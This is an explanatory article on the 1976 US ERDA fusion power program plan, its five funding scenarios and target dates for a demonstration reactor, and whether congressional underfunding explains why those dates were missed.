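# The 1976 US fusion plan and whether underfunding explains its missed dates

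## Fusion power, the 1970s energy crisis and forecasts with an "if"

Fusion power is electricity made from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones. Fusion powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs, but nobody has yet built a power plant that runs on it. The US government has paid for research toward one since 1951. In 1976 the agency then in charge, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), published the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which set target dates that depended on funding. The planners estimated that a demonstration reactor could start up between 1993 and 2005 for roughly $15 billion. They worked out one of their five funding scenarios in detail, with a target of 1998.

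No demonstration reactor exists, and the government never provided the money that the dates depended on. Some people say fusion is late because the government underfunded it, while others say the dates would have slipped even with full funding.

### How a fusion reactor would work

Nuclei carry positive charge, so they repel each other, and the repulsion grows with the product of the two charges. Hydrogen has the smallest charge, so researchers start with it. Even so, two hydrogen nuclei that approach each other are about a thousand times more likely to bounce off than to fuse, according to *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, a 2002 overview by Dean, the physicist who chaired the planning committee in 1976. A reactor therefore has to hold its fuel together long enough for each nucleus to collide many times, and keep it hot enough (at least tens of millions of degrees) for some of those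 collisions to cause fusion.

At such temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms and the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. The plasma would cool at once if it touched a solid wall. Charged particles follow magnetic field lines, so a suitably shaped field can keep the plasma off the wall. Physicists call this magnetic confinement.

ERDA's planners expected the first reactors to burn deuterium and tritium, forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons in the nucleus. Their nuclei fuse into helium and release a fast neutron. ERDA found that, of all the fuels under study, deuterium-tritium needed the lowest temperature by at least a factor of five and the lowest *nτ* by at least a factor of ten. *nτ* is the density of the plasma, *n*, multiplied by the energy confinement time, *τ*, which is roughly how long the plasma holds its heat. A thin plasma that cools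 slowly can therefore reach the same *nτ* as a dense one that cools fast.

Deuterium-tritium is the easiest fusion fuel to burn, but it is hard to build a reactor around. Only about a fifth of the energy comes out in charged particles. Neutrons carry off the rest and make the reactor's structure radioactive. Tritium is also radioactive, and a plant would have to breed it from lithium.

The leading machine in 1976 was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine the plasma. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced far better confinement in tokamaks than anyone had achieved elsewhere, and laboratories in other countries hurried to build their own. ERDA judged the tokamak closer to a demonstration reactor than any other design, but kept funding alternatives in case one overtook it.

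The standard measure of progress toward a reactor is *Q*, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Breakeven is *Q* = 1. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for Congress, the largest tokamaks had reached a *Q* of about 0.6 with deuterium-tritium fuel by 2000, and a working reactor would need more than 10.

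A power plant needs a *Q* well above 1, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the heating equipment draws 200 megawatts of electricity to put 100 megawatts into the plasma, and turbines turn 40% of the heat they receive into electricity. At *Q* = 1, the plasma adds 100 megawatts of fusion power to the 100 that went in. The turbines make 80 megawatts from that, so the plant consumes more than twice what it generates. At *Q* = 10, there are 1,100 megawatts of heat and the turbines make 440 megawatts of electricity. Subtracting the 200 for heating leaves 240, some of which must power the magnets, pumps and refrigerators.

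### From experiment to power plant

Breakeven comes early in ERDA's plan. The agency's next big machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, would be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It would be followed by either a prototype power reactor or a reactor to test ignition, the point at which fusion itself keeps the plasma hot. An Experimental Power Reactor would then reliably make more electricity than it used. The demonstration reactor, or DEMO, would come after that. A separate reactor would test materials and components along the way.

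The planners required a DEMO to produce power safely, reliably and at a competitive price, in a design that "extrapolates readily to commercial reactors". Private manufacturers would then build the commercial plants and sell them to electric utilities. A machine that only reaches breakeven, or generates a little electricity, is therefore not the DEMO for which the plan gave a date. It would still be far from one, as Rowberg expected the engineering problems (turning the heat into electricity, refueling, removing spent fuel from the plasma) to be about as difficult as the physics.

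No DEMO exists as of late 2026. The title of MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), published in late October, is still accurate. Only one machine has achieved net fusion energy, as Shankland (2026) noted in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* on the Commonwealth Fusion Systems blog. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, fires lasers at a fuel pellet and does not confine the fuel with magnets. Its gain also counts only the laser light that reached the target, not the much larger amount of electricity used to power the lasers. Commonwealth expects its own tokamak, SPARC, to be next. The company calls SPARC a "demonstration machine", but it is meant to demonstrate *Q* above 1, which is well short of a DEMO in the 1976 sense.

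Commonwealth, Helion Energy and TAE Technologies say they will deliver commercial fusion plants by the early 2030s, and private fusion firms have raised almost $10 billion in a decade, according to Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*. Helion's date for supplying Microsoft is 2028, per TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The latest step on record is modest. State regulators approved a license on November 20 for a company that had only recently broken ground on a test facility, according to Proctor (2026), in *New Mexico Agency Backs Pacific Fusion Radioactive Materials License*.

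### The oil shock, ERDA and the money

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and cut their output. The price of a barrel rose from $2.90 to $11.65 by January 1974, according to Corbett's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. President Nixon was already asking Congress to gather the government's scattered energy research into one agency, and the embargo gave the request some urgency. But President Ford did not sign the law creating the agency, ERDA, until October 11, 1974, according to Buck's *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (1982). ERDA opened on January 19, 1975, and took over fusion and other programs from the abolished Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Energy replaced ERDA on October 1, 1977, according to the department's *Timeline of Events*, less than fifteen months after the fusion plan came out.

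Nobody in Congress thought that fusion would replace imported oil within a few years. In 1975 the House appropriations committee backed both fusion and solar power while placing the payoff "in the distant future". What the shock did was make distant supplies seem worth paying for, and the fusion budget rose steeply. Rowberg gives the appropriations in the dollars of each year and again at the prices of 2000:

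| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | At year-2000 prices ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 39.7 | 143.6 |
| 1974 | 56.8 | 189.8 |
| 1975 | 104.8 | 316.8 |
| 1976 | 157.0 | 443.2 |
| 1977 | 312.4 | 815.3 |

(The government moved the start of its fiscal year in 1976, and fusion received a further $47 million for the three months in between.)

The embargo was only one reason fusion budgets grew. By the start of the decade, House appropriators had begun to worry about fuel supplies and were complaining about the slow pace of fusion research. The administration's request for fiscal 1974, which began in July 1973, before the embargo, was already 17% higher than the previous year's. The tokamak results also mattered, because they gave Congress a reason to think that more money would lead to progress.

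The right-hand column of the table is in constant dollars, meaning sums restated at the prices of a single year. Between 1973 and 1977 the budget grew almost eightfold in the dollars of the day but less than sixfold in constant dollars, because prices rose by nearly 40%. ERDA stated its costs in constant fiscal-1978 dollars. By Rowberg's conversion, the plan's $15 billion comes to about $37 billion at 2000 prices. What the planners asked for and what Congress paid have to be compared in the same year's dollars, or inflation will make the later budgets look more generous than they were.

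The people who wrote the plan knew the machines better than anyone else, but they would also spend the money and so had a budget to defend. Robert Hirsch, a physicist who had run the fusion program since 1972, started the work in December 1975, shortly before he was promoted to assistant administrator at ERDA. Edwin Kintner, the director of ERDA's Division of Magnetic Fusion Energy, guided and approved it. Stephen Dean chaired the planning committee, and researchers at the national laboratories, universities and several companies sent comments.

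At hearings in 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission named 1980 as a possible date for proving fusion scientifically feasible, assuming adequate funding. Rowberg reports that the program got more money than the administration had requested because of conditional forecasts like this one.

### What the "if" can mean

A conditional forecast has the form "if C happens, then E will happen by date T", where C is the condition. For example, a builder might say "pay the deposit by March and your kitchen will be finished by June". If the customer pays on time and the kitchen is still unfinished in July, the builder was wrong. But if the customer never pays, we can learn very little about the builder's judgment from the unfinished kitchen.

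In the fusion plan, the condition is a stream of funding, the event is a working DEMO, and the reference date is 1998. The wording is looser than the builder's. ERDA wrote that with the money a reactor "could" operate in the stated period, depending on how the early funding ran and on "progress", a second condition that funding could not guarantee.

"If funded, then by 1998" also has two readings that are easy to confuse. On the causal reading, funding would bring about the result. If the money were added to the world as it stood in 1976, physics included, a DEMO would follow by 1998. On the evidential reading, funding and success merely tend to occur together. Most of the possible histories in which Congress paid in full also include a DEMO by 1998. The builder's promise has the same ambiguity. A deposit helps a kitchen finish on time because it buys cabinets and reserves a crew. But customers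 who pay on time have often also settled on a design they won't change, so their kitchens would tend to finish early anyway. If a relative pays the deposit for an indecisive customer, the cabinets arrive, but the customer's indecision can still delay the work.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose that in 1976 fusion was equally likely to be tractable or hard. With full funding, the probability of a DEMO by 1998 is 0.8 if fusion is tractable and 0.1 if it is hard. Congress watches the experiments and keeps funding the plan in full with probability 0.8 if fusion is tractable and 0.2 if it is hard.

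For the causal reading, force the money through whatever the experiments show. The chance of a DEMO, which statisticians write P(E | do(C)), is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

For the evidential reading, look only at the histories in which Congress chose to pay. Fusion is tractable in 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80% of them, so the ordinary conditional probability, P(E | C), is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

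Both figures are correct answers to "how likely is a DEMO by 1998, if funded?", but someone who read the 0.66 as the effect of the money would overestimate how much funding helps. The evidential figure would be the lower of the two if Congress paid most when the program was in trouble, because full funding would then be a bad sign.

ERDA's planners mostly wrote as if they had the causal reading in mind. They listed need, intent and funding as "policy variables" that people outside the program would set, listed physics and engineering results separately as technical variables, and drew up a different program for each level of funding. But in their flow chart, the technical results also fed back into the goals that the fusion division would propose, and the division had to settle the pace with ERDA's leadership, the White House budget office and Congress. The aggressive scenario behind the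 1998 date also expanded the work only on the assumption "that adequate progress is evident", so a Congress that followed the plan exactly would have provided full funding only while the experiments were going well.

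## What the 1976 plan forecast

ERDA drew up five schedules instead of one because people outside the fusion program would decide the policy variables (need, intent and funding). The planners called the schedules Program Logics and numbered them I to V, from steady research to the fastest program they thought practical.

### Five levels of funding

For Logics II to V, the planners added up what the program would cost from fiscal 1978 until a DEMO started operating. All costs below are in constant fiscal-1978 dollars.

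| Logic | ERDA's name for it | DEMO starts | Total cost ($ billion) | Cost in fiscal 1978 ($ million) | Peak year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Level of effort research | no date | no total | – | – |
| II | Moderately expanding, sequential | 2005 | 16.2 | 303 | 855 (2000) |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 410 | 1,041 (1995) |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 437 | 1,329 (1990) |
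| V | Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 | 650 | 2,196 (1983) |

The Logics differ in what has to happen before a new project can start. Under Logic II, a project waits until there is money for it, and existing commitments come first. Under Logic III, it starts once there is a scientific case for it. Under Logic IV, it starts as soon as the planners can define the need, and money is a secondary concern. Under Logic V, the government meets "all reasonable requests" immediately and rushes construction. Logic I pays for research "at an arbitrary level" to build basic understanding. It has no schedule for reaching a reactor, and ERDA left it out of its cost tables.

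ERDA also worded these dates carefully. Under Logic II, a DEMO "might operate" early in the 21st century. Logics III and IV "would be aimed at" their dates, and under Logic V a plant around 1990 "would be the program goal". An aim is not quite a forecast, because a manager can set a tight target to keep people moving while privately expecting to miss it by a year or two. ERDA attached no probability to any of the dates, so it's hard to tell how confident the planners were in them.

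The total costs of Logics II, III and IV are close, and the faster programs are slightly cheaper. ERDA was in effect offering Congress a DEMO twelve years sooner under Logic IV than under Logic II, for about $1.5 billion less. All three programs spend $2.6 billion on building tokamaks, but the faster ones pay for staff, running experiments and supporting research over fewer years. Those operating costs come to $10.1 billion over 28 years in Logic II, $9.0 billion over 21 years in Logic III and $8.3 billion over 16 years in Logic IV.

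The faster programs look less attractive when future costs are discounted. Economists discount them because a government that pays in 2000 instead of 1980 can use the money for something else for twenty years. At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a year, the totals become roughly $8.2 billion for Logic II, $9.5 billion for Logic III and $10.1 billion for Logic IV, so the slow program becomes the cheapest. Politicians also care about costs that fall during their time in office. Over the first five years, fiscal 1978 to 1982, Logic II would have cost $1.7 billion, Logic III $2.8 billion and Logic IV $3.5 billion.

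Logic V is the exception to the pattern that faster schedules added little to the total cost. It would have cost $7.2 billion in those five years and $5.4 billion more than Logic IV overall, to finish about three years sooner. Most of the extra money would have gone into construction. Spending on building tokamaks rises from $2.6 billion under Logic IV to $4.1 billion under Logic V, and spending on building machines of other designs rises from $2.0 billion to $4.9 billion.

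### The machines on the way to a DEMO

The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. Its main line was a series of tokamaks, plus an engineering test reactor that might or might not be one:

| Facility | Work begins | Work ends | Assumed cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) | already under way | 1981 | 230 from fiscal 1978, with later spending |
| Prototype power reactor or ignition test reactor | 1979 | 1985 | 400 |
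| Engineering test reactor | 1982 | 1988 | 500 |
| Experimental power reactor | 1985 | 1991 | 800 |
| DEMO | 1991 | 1998 | 1,200 |

The date of 1998 comes from adding up construction times. The prototype takes six years, the experimental power reactor another six and the DEMO seven, and 19 years from 1979 is 1998. Work on each machine begins in the year the previous one is finished, and work on the prototype begins two years before TFTR has burned any tritium. Engineers would normally want to run a new machine for a while before designing its successor. The schedule is a little less reckless than it sounds, because spending on the DEMO starts slowly and peaks only in 1995, which would have left time to change the design based on results from the experimental power reactor. But if any earlier machine ran late, or worked badly enough to need a redesign, the DEMO would be late too.

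Logic II has the same tokamaks at the same prices, but its DEMO comes seven years later. Five of those years are due to funding for the prototype starting in 1984 instead of 1979.

The DEMO accounts for $1.2 billion, or about 8%, of the cost of Logic III. Construction of every kind, for all the designs under study, costs $5.5 billion, operations $9.0 billion, and equipment $1.0 billion. Most of the total was for two decades of research into how to build a DEMO, so Congress could not have bought one for $1.2 billion alone.

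About $2.0 billion of the construction money was for alternatives in case the tokamak fell short. One was the magnetic mirror, an open-ended tube in which stronger fields near the ends reflect particles back toward the middle. Another was the theta pinch, in which a sudden, powerful field squeezes the plasma. ERDA budgeted for prototypes of competing designs and a second experimental power reactor, but only one DEMO, so the program would eventually have had to choose one design.

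The mirror reactor was a weak backup to the tokamak in 1976. Recent mirror designs assumed a *Q* of only 1.0 to 1.1, and ERDA said that getting any net electricity at that level would take stringent engineering. If the tokamak failed, the planners expected a DEMO around 2004 if the mirror replaced it, or around 2007 if a theta pinch or some other design did.

ERDA called this approach "roll-forward" because planners start from the current program and decide what to build next. They also worked backward from the DEMO they wanted, listing 21 "Major Program Elements" it would need. Each element had to pass four stages of testing, from early tests to a full-scale prototype. Only four of the 21 were physics, so a program could achieve what physicists usually mean by a fusion breakthrough and still have most of the list to complete. Those four were how confinement changes with the size and conditions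 of the plasma, how to keep impurities out, how much pressure a given magnetic field can hold, and how a burning plasma behaves. The other 17 were engineering and economics, including superconducting magnets, materials, tritium handling, and whether workers could maintain the plant well enough to keep it running.

### The same money and three different dates

Funding was only half of the condition. Even with every dollar of Logic III, the planners expected different dates depending on what the experiments found, and they scheduled a formal review for each design to decide which path to take. The tokamak's review was due in 1979. Reviewers would rate each critical parameter "good", "fair" or "poor", then give one overall rating for physics and another for engineering. The ratings would determine the next machine:

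- On the optimistic path, the program skips the prototype and goes straight to an experimental power reactor. A second one follows, and the DEMO runs in 1995.
- The reference path is the sequence in the table above, with a DEMO in 1998.
- On the pessimistic path, the program first builds another large experiment that runs on hydrogen. The prototype has to wait until 1985, and the DEMO runs in 2005.
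- After a "poor" result, nobody starts a new reactor. The program reviews the tokamak again in 1982, using results from TFTR and from upgraded older machines, and there is no date for a DEMO.

Mirrors and theta pinches had their own reviews and their own spreads of dates, all at Logic III funding:

| Design | Review | Optimistic DEMO | Reference DEMO | Pessimistic DEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 1979 | 1995 | 1998 | 2005 |
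| Magnetic mirror | 1982 | 2001 | 2004 | 2009 |
| Theta pinch | 1985 | 2004 | 2007 | 2012 |

At a single level of funding, how well the tokamak's physics and engineering turned out could move the DEMO's date by ten years, even excluding the "poor" result. Cutting the funding from Logic IV to Logic II moves the date by twelve years. Disappointing experiments on a Logic III budget put the DEMO in 2005, the same year as the reference case on a Logic II budget. So if Congress had fully funded Logic III and no DEMO had run by 1998, that alone would not have contradicted the plan. It would have meant the program was on one of the worse paths, and ERDA never said how likely those were.

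Postponing a decision could set the program back as much as bad results could. If the 1979 review put off the choice of a prototype until 1983, the planners expected the DEMO to slip six years, from 1998 to 2004, and it might then be a mirror instead of a tokamak. The slip would be longer than the four-year wait because the program made its major decisions at fixed points. ERDA noted that it could recover some of the lost time by allowing decisions at any point between 1979 and 1983.

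Tokamaks in 1976 were still far from the conditions a reactor needed. A reactor needed a plasma temperature of about 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or 116 million degrees Celsius, while the nuclei in existing tokamaks typically reached 0.5 to 1.5 keV. It might also need 100 megawatts of heating from particle beams or radio waves. Beam experiments at the time used about 0.3 megawatts, and TFTR was to have 20. The plasma current would have to grow about tenfold from the million amperes planned for the Princeton Large Torus, the newest big American tokamak.

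Extrapolating that far was risky because ERDA's physicists had a theoretical reason to expect a significant change in how energy moves through the plasma once the electrons got hotter than 1 to 2 keV, about the highest temperature reached so far. The Princeton Large Torus had begun operating in December 1975 and was supposed to explore the hotter range. Two more large tokamaks, Doublet III in California and the Poloidal Divertor Experiment at Princeton, were due to start in early 1978. A year or two of results from those two would have been available for the 1979 review, but none from TFTR.

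### How much risk the dates assumed

The planners could also move the dates by accepting more risk. ERDA noted that a program could aim for the same date with less money, or an earlier date with the same money, if its managers required less research and fewer demonstrated results before taking the next step. In the tokamak sequence, for instance, they could skip the prototype without waiting for good results. This would save several years if the experimental power reactor worked, but lead to an expensive failure if it didn't.

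This makes it hard to compare the Logics. A faster program leaves less time to learn from each machine, which raises the risk, but a better-funded one can try more things at once and build facilities with overlapping purposes, which lowers it. ERDA concluded that it was "not possible to quantify the net change in risk" between Logics, so the planners could not say whether the 1993 date was more or less likely to be met than the 2005 date.

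The plan opens with a broader warning that it was a management tool that would change as results came in, not "a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal", and that the program would not necessarily build every machine in it. This was sensible for a research program meant to last decades, but it also made the forecast hard to test, since a planner who expects to revise the route can treat almost any delay as a revision. The firmest commitments are the branches of the 1979 review, which set out in advance what the planners would do and roughly when a DEMO would follow.

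### From "might never be built" to "fusion never"

Most people who know the plan today know it from a chart of fusion budgets with one line marked "fusion never". ERDA was less definite about Logic I, the scenario behind that line. It wrote that if research continued at the Logic I pace, "a practical fusion power system might never be built", but two pages later it wrote that the same level of funding "will result in a DEMO far out in time".

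The plan's accounts suggest why a small budget might never be enough. Under Logic III, operations were to cost $247 million in fiscal 1978, before any construction. Logic I would have had less research to run but a similar problem. A budget that covers only existing laboratories and experiments leaves nothing for the next machine, even if it continues for another twenty years.

The phrase "fusion never" does not appear in the running text of the plan's summary volume. It could have come from a companion volume, such as the longer one on long-range planning or the executive summary, which *Executive Summary for 1976 Magnetic Fusion Plan* (2021) describes as a 16-page color brochure with figures. But the summary volume does include the agency's own description of Logic I, which uses the word "might".

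ERDA's chart on page 10 of that volume was also more complicated than the later charts based on it. It plotted the operating budget for each of the five Logics from 1970 to 2010, along with the dates when a DEMO could start. The dates lay on separate lines for different assumptions about progress, including one labeled "pessimistic" and one labeled "reference", so the same budget led to different dates depending on the assumption.

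Dean, who chaired the planning committee, published a simpler picture of the plan in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). It shows the Logic III budget from 1976 onward in 1978 dollars, with the planned machines marked along it, the actual budget far below, and funding levels that later review panels had proposed. It omits the pessimistic dates, the word "never" and the other four Logics, including Logic I. Dean did hint in the text that more than money was involved, by making fusion power by 2000 conditional on building the test facilities "in a timely fashion".

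The version that spread came from six MIT researchers who answered readers' questions on the technology news site Slashdot in April 2012. The government was proposing to close Alcator C-Mod, the tokamak they worked on, and they urged readers to write to Congress. *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* linked to a graph based on the 1976 plan and restated in 2012 dollars. The researchers said it showed four paths to a reactor, the actual budgets in black, and a "business-as-usual funding case that would never lead to a reactor". ERDA had said only that this case, Logic I, "might" never lead to a reactor, and had described it as research at an arbitrary level, not as business as usual.

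Dean's organization, Fusion Power Associates, recommended the answers to its readers two days later, in *MIT Students and Researchers Weigh in on Fusion Issues* (2012). Bloggers and commenters picked up the graph, often including less and less of the plan. Daily Kos' *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013) gives the wrong year in its title but the correct one in its text. It directed readers to page 10 of the plan for a diagram of "4 different funding approaches" and concluded that actual funding had been below the level needed to achieve fusion. ERDA's chart on that page also includes a fifth Logic and a pessimistic line.

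By 2021 the label was being attributed to the original study. The New Yorker reported, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?*, that ERDA itself had projected "Fusion Never" at about a billion dollars a year in current money and fusion by 1990 at around nine billion. The physicist Steven Cowley told the magazine that actual spending had been about as high as it could be without ever producing fusion power.

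Those two figures give a misleading idea of the choice Congress faced. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1978 and 2021, so nine billion dollars matches the most expensive year of Logic V. The average year would have cost about 30% less. A billion dollars in 2021 was worth about $240 million in 1978. Logic II, which had a DEMO in 2005, would have started only about $60 million higher, at $303 million, but its budget grew to $855 million by 2000. The slowest program with a DEMO date differed from a research program that might never produce a reactor mainly in that its budget would keep growing for another two decades, so the "fusion never" figure is not an annual spending threshold for getting a reactor.

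A chart of annual budgets also makes it hard to see how similar the totals were. The line for Logic IV is far above the line for Logic II for years, but it stops twelve years earlier. The US budget also doesn't show how much other countries were doing. In 1976 the American program was about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years. ERDA designed its plan so that the United States could reach a DEMO without the other countries, but it also counted on their experiments to reduce the risk of failure.

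The most serious omission from the MIT graph is the plan's pessimistic line. Each of the graph's four paths represents a level of funding, so a reader would naturally blame the lack of a reactor on the gap between these paths and the actual budget. But ERDA's planners had allowed for a program that received all of its Logic III money, got poor results from the tokamak in 1979, and still had no date for a DEMO.

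## The case that missing money explains the missed dates

The MIT researchers who linked to the budget graph in 2012 wanted to measure the distance to fusion in dollars instead of years, and said it was about "$80-billion away". Dean wrote in 2004 that the program had been declining since 1980, in both budgets and new machines. He thought a demonstration plant could still run far sooner than the fifty years some people expected if the government committed to the engineering. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan, the director of Columbia University's fusion research center, blames funding at a "sub-critical level" and says the program stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough, not because the physics was impossible. The term comes from fission, where a sub-critical lump of uranium is too small to sustain a chain reaction. It suggests that funding below some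 threshold keeps a program alive without advancing it.

The 1976 plan gives some basis for measuring the remaining work in dollars, since Logics II, III and IV all cost around $15 billion in total despite finishing up to twelve years apart. But cost estimates can slip too. Logic III's $15.5 billion comes to about $55 billion at 2012 consumer prices. If the MIT figure covers the same work, the estimated cost of what remained in 2012 was higher than the 1976 estimate for the whole program.

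Dean, Paz-Soldan and the MIT group all work in fusion and would like larger budgets. Rowberg, who was writing for Congress and had no fusion program to defend, came fairly close to their view. He wrote that with the funding, researchers might have proved fusion scientifically feasible, and a demonstration plant could "possibly" have been running within the plan's time frame.

### Three claims about underfunding

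The underfunding explanation can mean at least three things:

- The forecast is unrefuted. ERDA said what could happen if the money came, the money did not come, and so the absence of a DEMO does not show that ERDA was wrong.
- Low funding caused some of the delay. With more money the United States would be closer to a DEMO than it is, whether by two years or by thirty.
- Full funding would have delivered a DEMO on time, which under Logic III means by 1998.

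Someone can accept that the forecast has not been refuted and reject everything else on the list. They can also believe both that low budgets delayed fusion by twenty years and that a fully funded DEMO would have been ten years late.

Paz-Soldan's account is mainly about the cause of the delay. So is most of Dean's, although Dean also wrote that a DEMO "could" have been on the grid by 2000 if the test facilities had been built promptly. The MIT phrase is the closest to a promise that enough funding would have produced fusion power. Readers of the budget graph can easily move from the claim that underfunding caused the delay to the stronger claim that full funding would have brought success, because the same gap between two lines seems to illustrate both.

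### What Congress paid, in the plan's dollars

ERDA stated its costs in fiscal-1978 dollars, while Rowberg restates every appropriation at year-2000 prices. The 1978 appropriation was $325.35 million in the money of the day and $793.84 million at 2000 prices, a ratio of 2.44. Dividing Rowberg's whole column by 2.44 therefore puts it in the plan's dollars, ready to compare with ERDA's yearly budgets for Logics II and III. (The scanned text of the plan has a few wrong digits. The Logic II total for 1979 reads 191, for example, but its parts add up to 291. The figures below are the ones that make the rows and columns add up.)

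| Fiscal year | Appropriated ($ million, FY1978 prices) | Logic II | Logic III | Share of Logic II | Share of Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 303 | 410 | 107% | 79% |
| 1979 | 322 | 291 | 430 | 111% | 75% |
| 1980 | 297 | 329 | 527 | 90% | 56% |
| 1981 | 298 | 386 | 648 | 77% | 46% |
| 1982 | 322 | 403 | 755 | 80% | 43% |
| 1983 | 314 | 389 | 715 | 81% | 44% |
| 1984 | 303 | 413 | 650 | 73% | 47% |
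| 1985 | 273 | 415 | 686 | 66% | 40% |
| 1986 | 231 | 506 | 794 | 46% | 29% |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 | 28% | 23% |
| 1995 | 168 | 600 | 1,041 | 28% | 16% |
| 1998 | 99 | 683 | 654 | 14% | 15% |
| Total 1978–85 | 2,454 | 2,929 | 4,821 | 84% | 51% |
| Total 1986–98 | 2,088 | 8,020 | 10,693 | 26% | 20% |
| Total 1978–98 | 4,542 | 10,949 | 15,514 | 41% | 29% |

Congress paid 29% of what Logic III required by 1998. The underfunding case rests mainly on that figure, but it doesn't show how the shortfall developed.

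Funding began close to the plan. For fiscal 1977, which started less than three months after the plan came out, Congress appropriated $312 million, slightly more than the $304 million in Logic III. Over the next three years it provided $944 million, compared with $923 million in Logic II. So for a while the United States fully funded one of ERDA's schedules, the slow Logic II, which planned a DEMO for 2005.

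Payments then stayed at around $300 million a year until 1984, while Logic III called for a budget that grew from $410 million to $755 million in four years. The program fell behind because its budget did not grow, and the collapse in funding came later. Nearly four-fifths of the shortfall against Logic III by 1998, and 93% of the shortfall against Logic II, came after 1985.

The early shortfall still did the most to put the 1998 date out of reach. To meet that date, Logic III's 19-year building sequence had to begin with the prototype reactor in 1979, but nobody had begun the prototype by the end of fiscal 1985. Even if Congress had provided full funding from then on, the same sequence would have ended in about 2005. The later collapse in fusion budgets can help explain why there was no DEMO in 2005 or 2015, but not why there was none in 1998, because the plan's reference path could already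 no longer meet that date.

The percentages depend somewhat on how one adjusts for inflation. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, prepared *Data for Figures* for a study of fusion. Its tables use separate price indexes for operations, equipment and construction, and slightly different budget figures. On that basis, actual funding from 1978 to 1985 was 79% of Logic II and 48% of Logic III, instead of 84% and 51%.

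### Construction money ran out first

The same tables list construction spending separately, which Rowberg's do not. The distinction matters because only construction money pays for building the next machine. In fiscal-1978 dollars, the government spent about $428 million on fusion construction from 1978 to 1982, compared with $446 million planned under Logic II and $961 million under Logic III. From 1983 to 1985 it spent about $76 million, compared with $260 million under Logic II and $715 million under Logic III.

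The total budget looked almost level until 1984, but construction funding had already fallen by more than half in a single year, from $114 million in 1982 to $48 million in 1983, unadjusted for inflation. By 1986 it was under $13 million. Paz-Soldan dates the collapse in funding to the late 1980s, when oil prices fell. That is roughly right, if a little late, for the total budget, but several years too late for spending on new machines.

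These accounts also allow a more precise definition of "sub-critical" than Paz-Soldan's. Logic II budgeted $300 million for operations in 1985, not counting equipment and construction. The entire fusion appropriation that year was $273 million. By 1998 the appropriation was $99 million, while Logic II called for $430 million for operations. A program in that position has to shut something down before it can build anything large. For the same reason, 29% of the money would have bought less than 29% of the progress toward a DEMO. Over the 21 years, total appropriations came to about half of what Logic III budgeted for operations alone.

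### The Act of 1980

The executive branch had not chosen Logic III. Rowberg reports that the administration preferred a slower pace and a smaller budget, and that the congressional committee overseeing atomic energy heard in 1976 that a DEMO could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable", told the program to aim for the late 1990s and authorized extra funds.

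However, an authorization only permits spending. The money comes from a separate appropriation, which different committees prepare. From fiscal 1978 to 1985, presidents requested $3,258 million for fusion and Congress appropriated $3,257 million. The two figures differed by up to $43 million in individual years, but overall Congress did not substantially cut what presidents requested. Nobody who controlled the budget was proposing funding close to the level in Logic III.

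In 1979 the House science committee asked the Department of Energy what a faster program would cost. The department estimated $12.1 billion for a DEMO in 1995 and $11.9 billion for one in 2000, counting from 1981 and in 1981 dollars. As in the 1976 plan, a faster schedule added little to the total cost but greatly raised peak annual spending. Spending would have passed $1 billion a year on the faster schedule, compared with a peak of $700 million on the slower one. Rowberg thinks these annual sums were probably the main reason the department did not choose the faster schedule.

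The new estimates are somewhat suspect. In fiscal-1978 dollars, the $11.9 billion comes to about $9.0 billion, whereas Logic III included $14.1 billion of spending from 1981 onward. In three years the government had cut its estimate of the remaining cost by more than a third while moving the date back by only two years.

In the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on October 7, 1980, Congress called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a DEMO by 2000, and directed the department to concentrate on engineering. Dean describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. Over the next twenty fiscal years, Congress appropriated $6.8 billion before adjusting for inflation, or about $5 billion at 1981 prices. Dean writes that the Act's provisions "were never implemented".

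The Act is strong evidence of what Congress was willing to endorse but much weaker evidence of what was feasible, because Congress based its confidence partly on the 1976 plan. The Act's date of 2000 therefore does little to confirm ERDA's date of 1998.

### Machines that the government canceled or never built

Setting Logic III's main machines beside what happened to them shows where the sequence broke:

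| Machine in Logic III | Planned end of work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) | 1981 | Ran until 1997, when Congress had it closed |
| Large mirror experiment | 1981 | A larger mirror machine, finished in 1986, never ran an experiment |
| Prototype or ignition test reactor | 1985 | The department canceled an ignition machine in the early 1990s |
| Engineering test reactor | 1988 | No US machine, despite the Act's 1990 target |
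| Experimental power reactor | 1991 | No US machine |
| DEMO | 1998 | No US machine |

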